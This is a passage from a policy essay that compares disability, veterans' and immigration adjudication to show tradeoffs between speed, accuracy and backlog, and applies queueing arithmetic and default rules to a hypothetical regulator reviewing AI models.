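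Reconsideration looks like the weakest layer. Of every 100 people who ask for it, about 15 win at recent rates, and if 77% of the other 85 appeal, 65 still go before a judge. For those 65, reconsideration mostly adds eight months of waiting. The 15 winners get their money sooner than they would through a hearing, and the agency avoids some expensive hearings. The Social Security Administration's *FY 2025 Actual Performance* reports output of 276 cases per staff-year in the state agencies and 83 in the hearing offices, so a hearing takes roughly three times the labour of a state-agency case.

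The agency dropped reconsideration in nine states and part of California in 1999 but had restored it everywhere by March 2020. A hearing at least adds information, because the judge sees the applicant and often sees new evidence. A second reviewer who can run new tests on an AI model has the same advantage.

### What waiting costs

GAO's figures suggest that Powell's opinion in *Mathews* was optimistic in treating delay as a temporary loss of income that back pay would repair. Of roughly 9 million applicants who appealed between fiscal 2008 and 2019, 109,725 died before receiving a final decision. Between fiscal 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy while waiting, or 1.3% of those who appealed in those years.

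Neither number measures harm caused by delay. GAO did not know why the applicants had died and did not try to establish why they had gone bankrupt. People who claim to be too ill to work die at higher rates than other people their age, and would do so under a faster system. Those waiting for a judge had a lower death rate than people who had recently been approved, 0.9% a year against 3.6%, because examiners approve many of the most serious cases at the start. Many applicants also filed for bankruptcy outside the waiting period, about 45,000 before they claimed benefits and 90,000 after their final decision.

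Of the people who went bankrupt while waiting for a decision, 44.6%, or about 21,000, were eventually approved for benefits. Earlier payment would not have prevented all of these bankruptcies, but it would presumably have prevented some, and back pay does not undo a bankruptcy.

*Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) estimates the causal effect of waiting on later work and earnings. It uses the same chance assignment of applicants to examiners, but compares fast examiners with slow ones instead of lenient with strict. An extra wait of about two months reduced the share of applicants who later earned above the programme's limit by 0.36 percentage points, or 3.5%. It reduced average annual earnings by $178, or about 5%. This is probably because applicants have to work little or not at all while they wait, and the longer they do so, the harder it is to go back.

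Two months is a small part of the time an appeal takes. If the damage grows in proportion to the delay, someone who waits another year and a half for a hearing loses several times as much, though the examiners in the study varied too little to establish this directly. The finding also means that procedure can hurt people who gain nothing from it. An applicant who really can work, and whom every reviewer will refuse, is worse off for having spent two years in the process.

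Awarding benefits can also have a downside. Maestas and colleagues found that, among applicants whose result depended on the examiner, receiving benefits lowered employment two years later by 28 percentage points. The effect ranged from nothing for people with the most severe impairments to 50 points for those with the least severe. A quick award therefore doesn't help everyone, and the harm from a mistaken one depends heavily on how severe the applicant's impairment is.

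### Production targets

An agency that wants shorter waits without more staff can ask its judges to work faster. In 2007 the Social Security Administration set its judges a goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year. Their union sued, arguing among other things that the goal pushed judges towards awarding benefits, since a refusal takes longer to justify. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015), another opinion by Posner, a federal appeals court treated this as a complaint about working conditions that did not belong in court, so the union's claim about the quality of decisions was never tried.

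Output per judge has been rising again, from about 299 decisions in fiscal 2024 to 355 in the year to July 2026, an increase of 19%. According to Chronicle Legal's figures, 1,186 judges made 354,582 decisions in the first period and 1,000 judges made 355,317 in the second. The approval rate barely changed, from 58.4% to 57.6%, but this is weak evidence that accuracy held steady. Judges who read files less carefully could make more wrong awards and more wrong refusals without changing the approval rate.

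The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans whom the Department of Veterans Affairs has refused benefits, went much further. Its output rose 62%, from 52,661 cases in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and it reported that 94% of its decisions were free of legal error. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, researchers who had studied the Board's records rejected the 94% figure.

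The Board's experience shows how an agency can come to believe that it has avoided the tradeoff between speed and accuracy, but none of this evidence shows that targets damage quality. Comparing output before and after a target was set cannot separate the target's effect from the effects of changes in staff, software or the mix of cases, and there is no trustworthy measure of quality to compare with output.

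### An experiment in quality review

The 94% figure came from a programme that happened to be an excellent experiment. For nearly fifteen years, the Board picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time lawyers. When a lawyer found a legal error, the judge received a memorandum and could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the appeals court sent back.

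Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues obtained internal records of almost 600,000 cases for *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019). Lawyers reviewed a random selection of the draft decisions, so the researchers could attribute any later difference between those cases and the rest to the review. Veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the court overturned them about as often. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect.

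Their explanation is that the programme's two purposes conflicted. The Board reported the share of drafts without errors as its accuracy rate, so every error a reviewer found made the Board look worse. The reviewers applied a forgiving standard, and many decisions they passed later failed in court. One of the researchers, David Ames, said in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019) that talented lawyers had produced "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors. A companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, describes similar confusion about the purpose of quality assurance at three federal agencies.

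The experiment is strong causal evidence against one kind of review layer, but weaker evidence against random checks in general. It compared drafts that reviewers read with drafts they did not, so it would miss any improvement that came from judges taking more care with all their drafts because any of them might be picked. Reviewers with a stricter standard might also have found more problems.

Even a good programme of this kind can correct only the errors in the decisions it samples. If reviewers read 10% of decisions and catch every mistake in them, 90% of the mistakes still go out. Random checks are much better for measuring the error rate. If 10% of 1,000 random files turn out to be wrong on careful review, the agency can estimate its error rate to within about two percentage points, whether it decides ten thousand cases a year or a million. The sample has to include approvals, which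 appeals never test, and the reviewers should not be the people whose performance is being measured.

The Board still checks a random sample of drafts each month and now also tracks what happens to its decisions in court. But it can't tell what to fix from an error rate alone, and according to GAO, it has not fully worked out what causes its common errors.

### Fast tracks for clear cases

If most final outcomes do not depend on the examiner, much of the procedure is applied to claims that were never in doubt. The Social Security Administration has tried to fast-track some of these claims. Quick Disability Determinations, which began in 2007, uses a statistical model to find applications that are very likely to succeed and whose evidence should be easy to get. Compassionate Allowances uses a list of about 300 conditions, such as certain cancers, that nearly always meet the medical standard.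 An older flag identifies claims involving terminal illness.

The agency is also using a scheme called Disability Examiner Decisional Authority, which it credits with more than 150,000 expedited cases since 2025.

There is much less evidence about the accuracy of these tracks than about their speed. The claims in Maestas and colleagues' study predate the two newer programmes, but they give some idea of what a good flag can do. People with diagnoses that suggested a terminal illness made up 0.8% of applicants and 2.1% of initial awards, so roughly 85% of them received an initial award, against 33% of all applicants. A flag that selects such people finds strong claims, but the high award rate does not show that the awards were all correct. An examiner who knows that a computer has marked a claim as likely to succeed may also check it less carefully.

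The two newer tracks sensibly speed up only awards. An application that the model or the list does not pick out gets the ordinary process, so if the software misses a strong claim, the applicant loses time but no rights. The danger is a quick mistaken award, and the agency can afford a few of those because each one costs a limited amount and a later review can end the payments.

A fast track for AI updates would work the same way, with quick approval for changes that look harmless and fuller review for the rest. But it could mistakenly approve harmful changes, and some of those could do far more harm than a wrongly granted disability pension. So it makes sense mainly for changes that a developer can reverse quickly.

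Sorting decisions by subject matter would not be enough. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani, Ho and colleagues, 2024) argues that risk can vary more within one field than between fields. In unemployment insurance, for example, a state agency might use AI to turn scanned forms into text, find documents, flag suspected fraud or decide a claim outright. A rule that calls all benefits work high-risk would require the same notices, consultations and opt-outs for software that reads forms as for software that decides claims. If enough people opted out of having software check their forms for blank answers, the agency would need a second, manual system, and everyone would wait longer. The paper gives examples and does not measure the variation, but the examples are persuasive. The disability data also support the argument, since the same office handles terminal cancers and ambiguous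 back injuries under the same statute.

They would instead match scrutiny to how much a system decides by itself, and have officials regularly check a random sample of its outputs. The same method would suit the disability fast tracks. The agency could send a few randomly chosen flagged claims through the ordinary process, with examiners who do not know about the flag, and count how often the answer changes. This would delay some very sick people, so the sample should be small, or the agency could pay them in the meantime. A developer that fast-tracks its updates could run the same test without making anyone wait, by releasing the updates first and then giving a random sample of them the full review.

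## What immigration adjudication shows about speed and accuracy

Everyone who waits for a disability decision loses something, but in immigration cases some people lose by waiting and others gain. A mistaken refusal in an immigration case can also send someone back to persecution, which back pay cannot make up for. American officials have tried far more ways of speeding up immigration cases than disability cases.

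Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide whether the government may deport a person and whether that person qualifies for asylum. Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, in the same department, and a person who loses there can petition a federal appeals court. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs both the courts and the Board, announced that the courts completed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal 2026 (EOIR, 2026). The courts' backlog peaked at 3.7 million cases in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Immigration court backlog subsides in second Trump administration* (2025). TRAC, a research group that analyses court records, put it at 3,318,099 cases at the end of February 2026, about 70% of them involving asylum seekers (*Immigration Court Operations*, 2026). But TRAC later reported that the average time to dispose of a case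 had risen from 698 days to 803 in a year.

Meanwhile, the Board's own backlog grew by 61% in fiscal 2026, to 325,774 appeals, according to *Surge in U.S. Immigration Backlog* (Soto, 2026). The Board completed about 46,400 cases that year, so its backlog amounts to about seven years of work at that pace. These figures imply that roughly 170,000 new cases reached the Board during the year, so much of the work that the courts finished had moved to the Board.

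### The 2002 streamlining

The same thing happened on a smaller scale after 2002. In February 2002 the Board had 57,949 pending cases, 38,843 of them more than a year old. A 1999 rule already let a single member, instead of a panel of three, uphold a judge's decision without writing an opinion. According to testimony from the American Immigration Lawyers Association, the result had to be correct, any errors had to be harmless, and the issue had to be either settled by precedent or too minor for a panel. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft made single-member decisions the norm. His rule also required the Board to defer to judges' findings of fact, and he reduced its membership from 23 to 11.

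The Department of Justice's *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* reports the changes in the backlog and in petitions to three federal appeals courts. The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* (January 2003) reports the rejection rates.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases pending at the Board | 56,000 (August 2002) | 28,000 (January 2006) |
| Appeals the Board rejected | 59% (October 2001) | 86% (October 2002) |
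| Petitions a year, Second Circuit | 533 | 2,550 (fiscal 2005) |
| Petitions a year, Ninth Circuit | 2,670 | 6,583 (fiscal 2005) |
| Petitions a year, Eleventh Circuit | 229 | 572 (fiscal 2005) |

The Board was clearing about 8,000 cases a year from its backlog, while these three courts alone received about 6,300 more petitions a year than before. A petition also takes more labour than a single-member decision, since it normally needs three judges and a government lawyer. So a good part of the Board's saving was work that judges and government lawyers now had to do.

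The Board's higher output was bound to lead to some increase in court petitions, because more decisions mean more people who lose. But *Why Are So Many People Challenging Board of Immigration Appeals Decisions* (Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin, 2005) found that people had also become much more likely to petition. The share of Board decisions challenged in court rose from roughly one in twenty to roughly one in four.

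It is harder to say whether the Board also made more mistakes. The Justice Department noted that the courts still upheld more than 90% of the Board decisions they reviewed, about the same share as before. But petitioners were challenging a larger share of the Board's decisions. If the courts overturned 10% of the decisions they reviewed in both periods, they overturned 0.5% of all Board decisions before the change (10% of one in twenty) and 2.5% afterwards (10% of one in four). The steady rate is also evidence against the idea that the new petitioners mostly wanted delay, since many hopeless petitions should have lowered the reversal rate.

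Still, a reversal in court does not prove that the person deserved to stay. When the Board affirmed without opinion, the court had only the immigration judge's reasoning to review, and it might send back a correct result because the judge had explained it badly. Posner complained in *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005) that the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, had reversed the Board in whole or part in 40% of 136 petitions over a year. That rate is so far above the national one that it may be due as much to the court as to the Board.

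The higher rejection rate is ambiguous too, because the Board's workload per member, its standard for reviewing facts and its mix of old cases all changed at once. Errors probably increased, since hurried reviewers had less chance to notice them, but the size of the increase cannot be measured from these figures. The figures are much better evidence that the work moved elsewhere.

Courts mostly accepted the new procedure. In *Denko v. INS* (2003), the Sixth Circuit rejected an asylum seeker's argument that due process required a separate Board decision for the court to review. The Third Circuit ruled against the Board in a narrower dispute. A refugee named Smriko had become a permanent resident, and his case depended on whether that had ended his refugee status. The Board had not settled this question, yet a single member affirmed without opinion. The short procedure itself was lawful, but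 the court found its use in this case arbitrary under the Board's own rules.

### What "Refugee Roulette" measured

If hurried review lets mistakes through, it matters how many the judges make. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag looked for mistakes in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) by comparing asylum decisions by officers, immigration judges, the Board and the federal courts, including about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. Nationally, female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%.

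Courts generally assign cases without regard to their merits, so judges in the same city should receive similar mixes of claims from the same country. If the two Miami judges did, and if each claim had one right answer, we can calculate the minimum number of errors they made. If half the claims were valid, the strict judge wrongly refused at least 45 of every 100 claims, and the lenient judge wrongly granted at least 38 of every 100. A different share of valid claims would shift errors from one judge to the other, but for any share between 5% and 88%, the two would together make at least 83 errors in 200 decisions.

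This bound applies to an extreme pair of judges, and chance or a specialised docket (detained applicants, for instance) could explain some of the gap. As with the disability examiners, the gap does not show which judge was more accurate. Both could have been wrong even if they had agreed, so disparities give a minimum error rate but not a maximum.

David Hausman's *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (2016) found that appeals did not narrow these gaps, although they did in disability cases. Strict judges ordered more people deported early, often before those people had found a lawyer or applied for protection, and they rarely appealed. The Board therefore saw few of the cases in which strict judges had done the most harm.

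### Targets and fast dockets

In October 2018 EOIR began evaluating immigration judges on whether they completed 700 cases a year and had fewer than 15% of their decisions sent back on appeal. The remand rate was a better measure here than it would be in the disability system, because the government can appeal a grant of asylum, so appeals can reveal wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals. But if Hausman is right, the remand rate would miss many of the worst refusals.

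Completions rose from about 195,000 in fiscal 2018 to about 277,000 in fiscal 2019, while EOIR was also hiring judges. New cases arrived even faster, so the backlog passed a million. EOIR suspended the completion target in October 2021, and by 2026 that target looked rather modest. TRAC reported nearly 6,000 pending cases per judge, which implies about 550 judges and roughly 1,700 completions each. Many of those completions are orders issued within minutes against people who did not appear.

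The target applied to all judges at once, so there was no comparison group to show its effect on accuracy. Patent examination provides better causal evidence. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) used the fact that US patent examiners get less time per application with each promotion. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, including ones that probably should have failed. Granting was easier because examiners have to find grounds to refuse. Time pressure in an immigration court may have the opposite effect, since the applicant usually has to prove the claim and a judge who stops listening early will tend to refuse.

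Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) studied asylum judges directly but did not examine their deadlines. A judge who had just granted asylum was up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse the next applicant, apparently because a run of grants felt wrong to the judge. The effect was stronger when the two decisions came close together, which is a reason to worry about packed dockets.

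Administrations of both parties put recently arrived families on faster dockets in 2014, 2018 and 2021. The usual test of these dockets is how many families fail to appear, because a judge can order an absent person deported without considering their claim. In June 2019 the acting Homeland Security secretary, Kevin McAleenan, told the Senate that 90% of families in a sample of about 7,000 cases had received deportation orders for failing to appear. The same month TRAC found that almost six in seven released families had attended their first hearing, and that more than 99% of those with lawyers had attended every hearing.

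Both figures could be right, because cases finish sooner when families miss their hearings. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 families, 150 miss their first hearing, and the judge orders them all deported that day. The other 850 file applications and wait for further hearings, and after three months perhaps 15 of them have a decision. Of the 165 finished cases, 91% ended in an order against an absent family, even though 85% of families came. The same caution applies to figures for the 2021 docket. A UCLA report on Los Angeles found that 72% of the docket's completed cases there had ended in such orders, and that about 70% of the families had no lawyer.

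*Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders*, an Associated Press report by Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman (2026), describes "mega" hearings at which one judge may have hundreds of cases in a day. Courts held more than 1,300 of them in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Many people now get little more than a month to prepare, down from about six months, and they are missing hearings at record rates.

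Short notice is a plausible cause, since people need time to find a lawyer and some may learn of the new date too late. Fear of arrest at the courthouse could also keep people away, so scheduling may not explain the whole increase. In September the Board made missing a hearing even riskier by overruling a 25-year-old precedent that had limited deportation orders against people who never received the mailed notice, according to Law360's *BIA Scraps Precedent Limiting In Absentia Removal Orders*. Officials can now rely on the latest address on file. A fast docket that produces many of these orders looks productive, even though each order shows only that someone was absent.

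### How delay changes who applies

The government has a serious argument for speed, because delay attracts people with hopeless asylum claims. Applicants can usually get a work permit while their claims are pending, so someone with a hopeless claim keeps the permit and loses nothing by waiting. Delay still harms applicants with strong claims, whose spouses and children may be in danger abroad and cannot join them until asylum is granted.

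Roughly, the gain from applying is

wT + qB − k

where w is the value of a year's permit, T the number of years the applicant holds it before a decision, q the chance of winning, B the value of asylum and k the cost of applying. Take invented figures of $10,000 for w, $100,000 for B and $8,000 for k, and a claim with a 2% chance. If the decision comes before the permit, the applicant loses $6,000 by filing. If the applicant works for four years first, filing gains $34,000. Every weak claim that this attracts then lengthens the wait for everybody else, which attracts more.

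Delay of this kind can make decisions worse even if the judges don't change. Suppose, as with the reviewers of AI models earlier, that a judge approves 90% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones. If 60% of claims are sound, about 13% of approvals are mistakes. If weak applicants bring the share of sound claims down to 30%, about 34% of approvals are mistakes.

The Immigration and Naturalization Service, which then handled asylum, acted on this reasoning in January 1995. Applicants had to wait 180 days for a work permit unless they were granted asylum sooner, and the agency aimed to finish cases within that time. It also roughly doubled its asylum officers and let them refer doubtful claims to an immigration judge instead of writing a refusal. New claims fell by 57% within a year, from about 123,000 to 53,000. Because the changes were made together, nobody can say how much each contributed,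 but extra officers alone are very unlikely to have deterred people from applying.

The agency also began to take the newest claims first. In an ordinary queue, a new applicant with a weak claim benefits from the long wait for a decision, whereas under this system the claim is refused quickly. Asylum offices dropped the practice in 2014 and returned to it in January 2018, when about 311,000 cases were waiting. However, someone who filed a strong claim three years ago may, through no fault of their own, wait indefinitely while newer applicants go ahead.

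Speed can protect honest claimants. The Justice Department told the Associated Press that delay harms immigrants with valid claims, and that the public has an interest in deporting people who have no right to stay. Andrew Arthur, of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, said there was "no credibility in the system that never reaches an end". He also worried that overloaded judges might burn out or deny people due process. The argument for speed is strongest when officers still consider each claim properly, as in 1995, when the agency paid for more of them. It gives much less support to deporting people for missing a hearing they had a month to prepare for.

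For AI models, the danger of delay depends on what a developer may do while it waits. If the developer may keep selling the model while its application is pending, a slow regulator will attract applications for models that could never pass. If the developer must hold the model back, delay has the opposite effect and hurts sound applications most.

### Expedited removal and the balancing test

Expedited removal, which Congress created in 1996, is the fastest procedure. An immigration officer tells a person the charge and takes a sworn statement. If the person has no valid papers, or used fraud to get in, the officer can order removal once a supervisor agrees. Anyone who expresses a fear of returning is supposed to see an asylum officer, and an immigration judge can review the decision if that officer rejects the claim. The process often takes days, and courts have very little power to review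 an individual order.

The government long used this procedure on people who had crossed a land border only if they were found within 100 miles of the border and within 14 days of entry. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security extended it to the statutory limit, so it now covers people anywhere in the country who entered without permission and cannot prove that they have lived in the United States continuously for two years.

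The immigrant group Make the Road New York sued, and in August 2025 a federal district court blocked the expansion in *Make the Road New York v. Noem* (2025). Applying the *Mathews* test, the judge found that people living in the country had a weighty interest in staying and that the procedure created a substantial risk of deporting people wrongly. She had evidence of that risk, since officers had failed to refer about 15% of the people who expressed fear and had deported several people who had been in the country for more than two years. She also found that the government's interest in swift removal did not outweigh the value of better safeguards, namely revised forms, better access to lawyers and more time.

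On June 23, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed her 2–1 in *Make the Road New York v. Mullin*. All three judges, including the dissenter, rejected *Mathews* as the governing test. They relied instead on *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), a case about notifying the beneficiaries of a trust, because the Supreme Court had used it in two deportation cases in 2025. *Mullane* requires notice that is reasonably calculated to tell people what is happening and give them a chance to object. Courts applying it do not consider whether another safeguard would prevent more errors.

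That choice made the error rate nearly irrelevant. Judge Justin Walker, for the majority, wrote that the 15% figure "bears little weight". He reasoned that the statute requires officers to refer people who express fear, so an officer who fails to do so is breaking the rules, and Congress had let courts review only the written policies. He also held that officials need not explain the two-year limit, since even criminal defendants have no right to be told their defences. Judge Robert Wilkins replied in dissent that the official forms have no question about how long a person has been in the country. He argued that people cannot prove their time in the country if they do not know it matters, and that they get no other chance after the interview.

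Walker's distinction between a policy and its execution may be a correct reading of the statute, but it is a poor guide for designing a procedure. A person wrongly deported suffers the same harm whether the policy or its execution was at fault, and a form that omits the decisive question will predictably produce such errors. Adding the question would cost almost nothing, but acting on the answers would cost more, because some people would falsely claim two years' residence and officers would have to keep people in detention while checking their claims. If each check cost $500 and a wrongful removal did $50,000 of harm (both figures are invented), asking would break even if it prevented one wrongful removal per hundred checks.

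The government can answer that Congress has already weighed all this. Congress set the limit at two years, put the burden of proof on the immigrant and chose a procedure that takes days over one that takes years. James Percival, Homeland Security's general counsel, told News From The States that the department had for years "arbitrarily limited" a power that the law gave it in full. This argument has force, especially for recent arrivals with no claim to stay, because giving them long hearings would mostly make everyone else wait longer. It does not justify using the procedure on people who have lived in the country for three years, because Congress excluded them.

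The expansion is now in force because the D.C. Circuit lifted the remaining block on July 17, 2026. Ten days later, Make the Road's lawyers asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, the ACLU of D.C.'s record of the litigation, *Make the Road NY v. Huffman*, listed no ruling on that request.

### The Board's 2026 appeal rules

The Justice Department has meanwhile tried to deal with the Board's backlog by having it dismiss most appeals almost immediately. EOIR's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an interim rule dated February 6, would have made review on the merits discretionary. According to a federal court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the Board would have dismissed every appeal unless a majority of all its members voted within 10 days to hear it. Most people would have had 10 days to appeal instead of 30. AILA's *Federal Court Blocks Key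 Portions of IFR Changing BIA Appellate Procedures* (2026) reports that the court blocked both provisions on March 8, the day before they were to take effect.

The department has since taken public comments and issued a final rule, which takes effect on December 17, 2026. The final rule adopts the interim rule with minor changes, according to the official abstract in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026) confirms the shorter deadline for most appeals.

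An appellant with a good case may now have to wait behind a seven-year backlog of appeals. If the Board could pick out the few hundred or few thousand cases that matter and decide them within months, that appellant and the judges who need its guidance on unsettled law would be much better off. Supreme courts choose their cases in much the same way.

But a supreme court usually chooses among cases that another appeals court has already reviewed, and it takes longer than ten days to choose. If appeals kept arriving at last year's rate, the Board's members would have to vote on nearly 700 every working day. They could hardly read the files, and AILA (2026) objected that the record would often be incomplete when they voted. AILA also predicted that the rule would shift errors and caseloads to the federal courts. That prediction is reasonable given what happened after 2002, though the shorter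 deadline may prevent some people from reaching those courts.

The deadline has also become stricter since the department announced it. On November 23, the Board ruled in *Matter of Gomez Pacheco* that it cannot excuse a late appeal even in extraordinary circumstances (Lerner, 2026, *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17*). Six days earlier, the department had cited the exception for such circumstances in defending the new rule, according to *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days* (Navarro, 2026). Someone whose lawyer falls ill on the ninth day and files late will now lose the appeal, however strong it was.

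## How backlogs defeat procedural protections

An appeal that takes seven years gives little protection, however carefully the Board of Immigration Appeals eventually decides it. A developer contesting a regulator's refusal might find even one year too long, because rivals could overtake its model by then.

### What people lose while they wait

Winning late does not undo everything that happened in the meantime. Some disability applicants died or went bankrupt before their final decision. A developer whose model is offline loses customers to its rivals, and some of those customers won't come back.

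Evidence also gets worse with age. According to The Regulatory Review's *Clearing the Asylum Backlog* (2025), asylum applicants wait 4.3 years on average in immigration court, and good claims can weaken as witnesses become unavailable and applicants forget details. Evidence about AI models probably ages faster. If a developer changes a model's safeguards in March, a reviewer who opens the file in September may be reading about a version no longer in use.

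Some people give up when the wait is long. *Holmes v. Knodell* concerned the telephone interviews that Missouri required for food assistance. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports that callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and that about half of all denials were procedural, meaning that the agency had not found the applicant ineligible. One plaintiff dialled ten times in three days. Repeat calls like these lengthen the queue, but the standard staffing formula for call centres assumes that people who hang up never call back, so it recommends too few staff. In a queue for AI reviews, a small firm might have to drop its case during a year's wait that a large developer could keep its lawyers working through.

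Overloaded officials also shorten the process informally. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the limit on real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L the reviewer time needed per submission and C the reviewer time available. A team with 250 reviewer days a year and 30 submissions that need 10 days each can leave five unreviewed, or it can give each one about 8 days and report that it reviewed all 30. The second course is harder to detect because hurried reviewers find fewer errors, so the team's record may look better.

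### The queueing formula

Delay becomes severe well before a team runs out of capacity. If a team reviews one case at a time, each case takes S days on average, and λ cases arrive per day, then the team is busy for a fraction ρ = λS of its time. This fraction is called its utilization.

Let N be the average number of cases in the system, including the one under review. A new case finds N cases ahead of it on average. Each of them needs another S days, and then the new case needs S days of its own. The average time in the system is therefore

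W = NS + S

A general result called Little's law states that N = λW, because the number of cases in the system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they stay. Substituting gives W = ρW + S, and hence

W = S / (1 − ρ)

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that nobody leaves the queue, and that the team never speeds up under pressure. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a half-finished case will take as long to finish, on average, as a new one. Utilization must be below 100%, or the queue grows without limit.

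For a team with 250 working days a year, the formula gives these results:

| Cases a year | Days of review per case | Utilization | Average days in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 60% | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 80% | 50 |
| about 24 | 10 | 95% | 200 |
| 15 | 12 | 72% | 43 |
| 20 | 12 | 96% | 300 |

When the caseload rises from 20 cases a year to 24, the average time to complete a case quadruples, although the team still spends ten days on each one. At 95% utilization, a case takes an average of 200 days, 190 of which are spent waiting.

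Real queues differ from this model. If every review took exactly ten days, the averages at 80% and 95% utilization would be 30 and 105 days. If a few reviews took far longer than the rest, the averages would be higher than those in the table. The table also shows long-run averages, and a new team working at 95% utilization would take many years to reach an average of 200 days. Individual waits can also be very unequal, which an average doesn't show. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) reports that the mean resolution time for 1,672 resolved issues in Apache software projects was 10.7 times the median.

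### One more step for every case

Suppose a legislature worries about wrongful refusals and requires the team to interview the developer for two days in every case. With 20 cases a year, the two extra days per case raise the team's utilization from 80% to 96%, and the average time to a decision eventually rises from 50 days towards 300.

If the interview saves one developer in twenty from a wrongful refusal, it helps developers on average only if a wrongful refusal is at least as bad as 5,000 working days of delay, or twenty years. For a team with only 15 cases a year, the same interview would add 18 days, and a wrongful refusal would need to be only as bad as about 360 days of delay. The economic form of the *Mathews* test must therefore count the delay a safeguard causes for everyone else in the queue, which can be much longer when the team is busy.

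Limiting the interview to cases with a real factual dispute would greatly shorten the average time. If a quarter of the 20 cases qualified, the average would be about 66 days.

### Deadlines and defaults

The obvious remedy for a backlog is a deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes Congress's options for agency rules, from nonbinding time frames to hard deadlines with penalties. But a deadline adds no reviewers, so an overloaded team can meet it only by doing less work on each case. The law also has to specify the default at deadline, which is the outcome that applies automatically if the reviewer has not decided in time.

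Default approval turns a backlog into false clearances, and default refusal turns it into false restraints. Let s be the share of late cases in which the model is sound, B the benefit of allowing a sound model and H the harm from allowing an unsound one. Default approval is better when

s × B > (1 − s) × H

If 95% of late cases are sound, approval is the better default as long as the harm of approving an unsound case is less than 19 times the benefit of approving a sound one. But late cases are probably not typical, since reviewers tend to finish the easy ones first. If only 70% are sound, the limit falls to about 2.3 times. A regulator that bases its default on the average submission will therefore approve too many cases.

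The default also changes how both sides behave. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) recommends that Congress write strong default rules into statutes, because regulated companies can now use litigation to delay or derail an agency's rules. A company has less reason to stall if it dislikes the default. Under default approval, a developer gains by answering questions slowly or sending reviewers thousands of pages. Under default refusal, the regulator can block a model by doing nothing, without anyone having to sign a refusal or give reasons. Stopping the clock while the developer owes an answer would remove its reason to answer slowly, but reviewers could then gain time by asking unnecessary questions.

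When reviewers miss a deadline, default approval suits changes that a developer can reverse within hours, and default refusal suits the publication of weights, which nobody can recall. Cases in between could go to a named senior official who must decide within a few days. This works only if few cases reach the official, who otherwise becomes the next bottleneck.

### Interim permission, triage and sampling

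A regulator can also let the applicant go ahead on limited terms during the review, for example by allowing a developer to release a model to a few hundred customers. This makes delay less harmful, but it can attract weak applications, as work permits did in the asylum system. Interim permission also tends to become permanent, because refusing a model after a year of use would disrupt everyone who relies on it.

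Triage, sorting cases early so that clear ones get a short process and hard ones a full one, lowers utilization. If the team diverts 5 of its 20 cases and the others still take 10 days each, utilization falls to 60% and the average time, including waiting, halves to 25 days. That is optimistic, because triage mostly removes easy cases. If the five would have taken 4 days each, the remaining 15 take 12 days on average, and the average time including waiting falls only to 43 days, before counting the time spent on sorting.

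Reordering the queue is a much weaker remedy because it leaves the total work the same. *Ten Days or Ten Years* (2024) describes Alex Bukasa, a Congolese immigrant who applied for asylum in 2015 and had waited more than four years when the policy of interviewing the newest applicants first sent him to the back of the line. Reordering can still discourage weak claims, but *Regulating Wait-Driven Requests in Queues* (Freund, Hausman and Weng, 2025) shows that a hybrid of oldest-first and newest-first can produce both a longer backlog and a less fair order than newest-first alone.

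Triage can also speed up the wrong cases. The legal scholar Kagan, as summarised in The Regulatory Review, observes that quickly rejecting weak asylum claims did not stop the backlog from growing, because strong claims still took a lot of time and money. Quickly approving clearly sound cases matters at least as much as quickly rejecting weak ones.

Random audits save more labour, but as with the veterans' appeals, they can correct errors only in the cases they sample. They can also miss the people whom the process has failed. Federal officials check random food-assistance files for payment errors, but Daw and colleagues point out that these checks do not measure whether applicants could reach an interviewer. An audit of completed AI reviews would likewise miss developers who withdrew and changes that nobody submitted.

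### Precedents and more staff

One careful decision can sometimes settle many cases. Kagan proposes deciding the claims of whole groups of asylum applicants together, as international refugee law allows. An AI regulator could publish a reasoned ruling that a certain kind of filter adjustment needs no review, and developers could then rely on it. But a mistaken precedent leads to the same error in every later case. Precedents about AI may also go out of date quickly, because an adjustment that was harmless on one model may be harmful on a more capable one.

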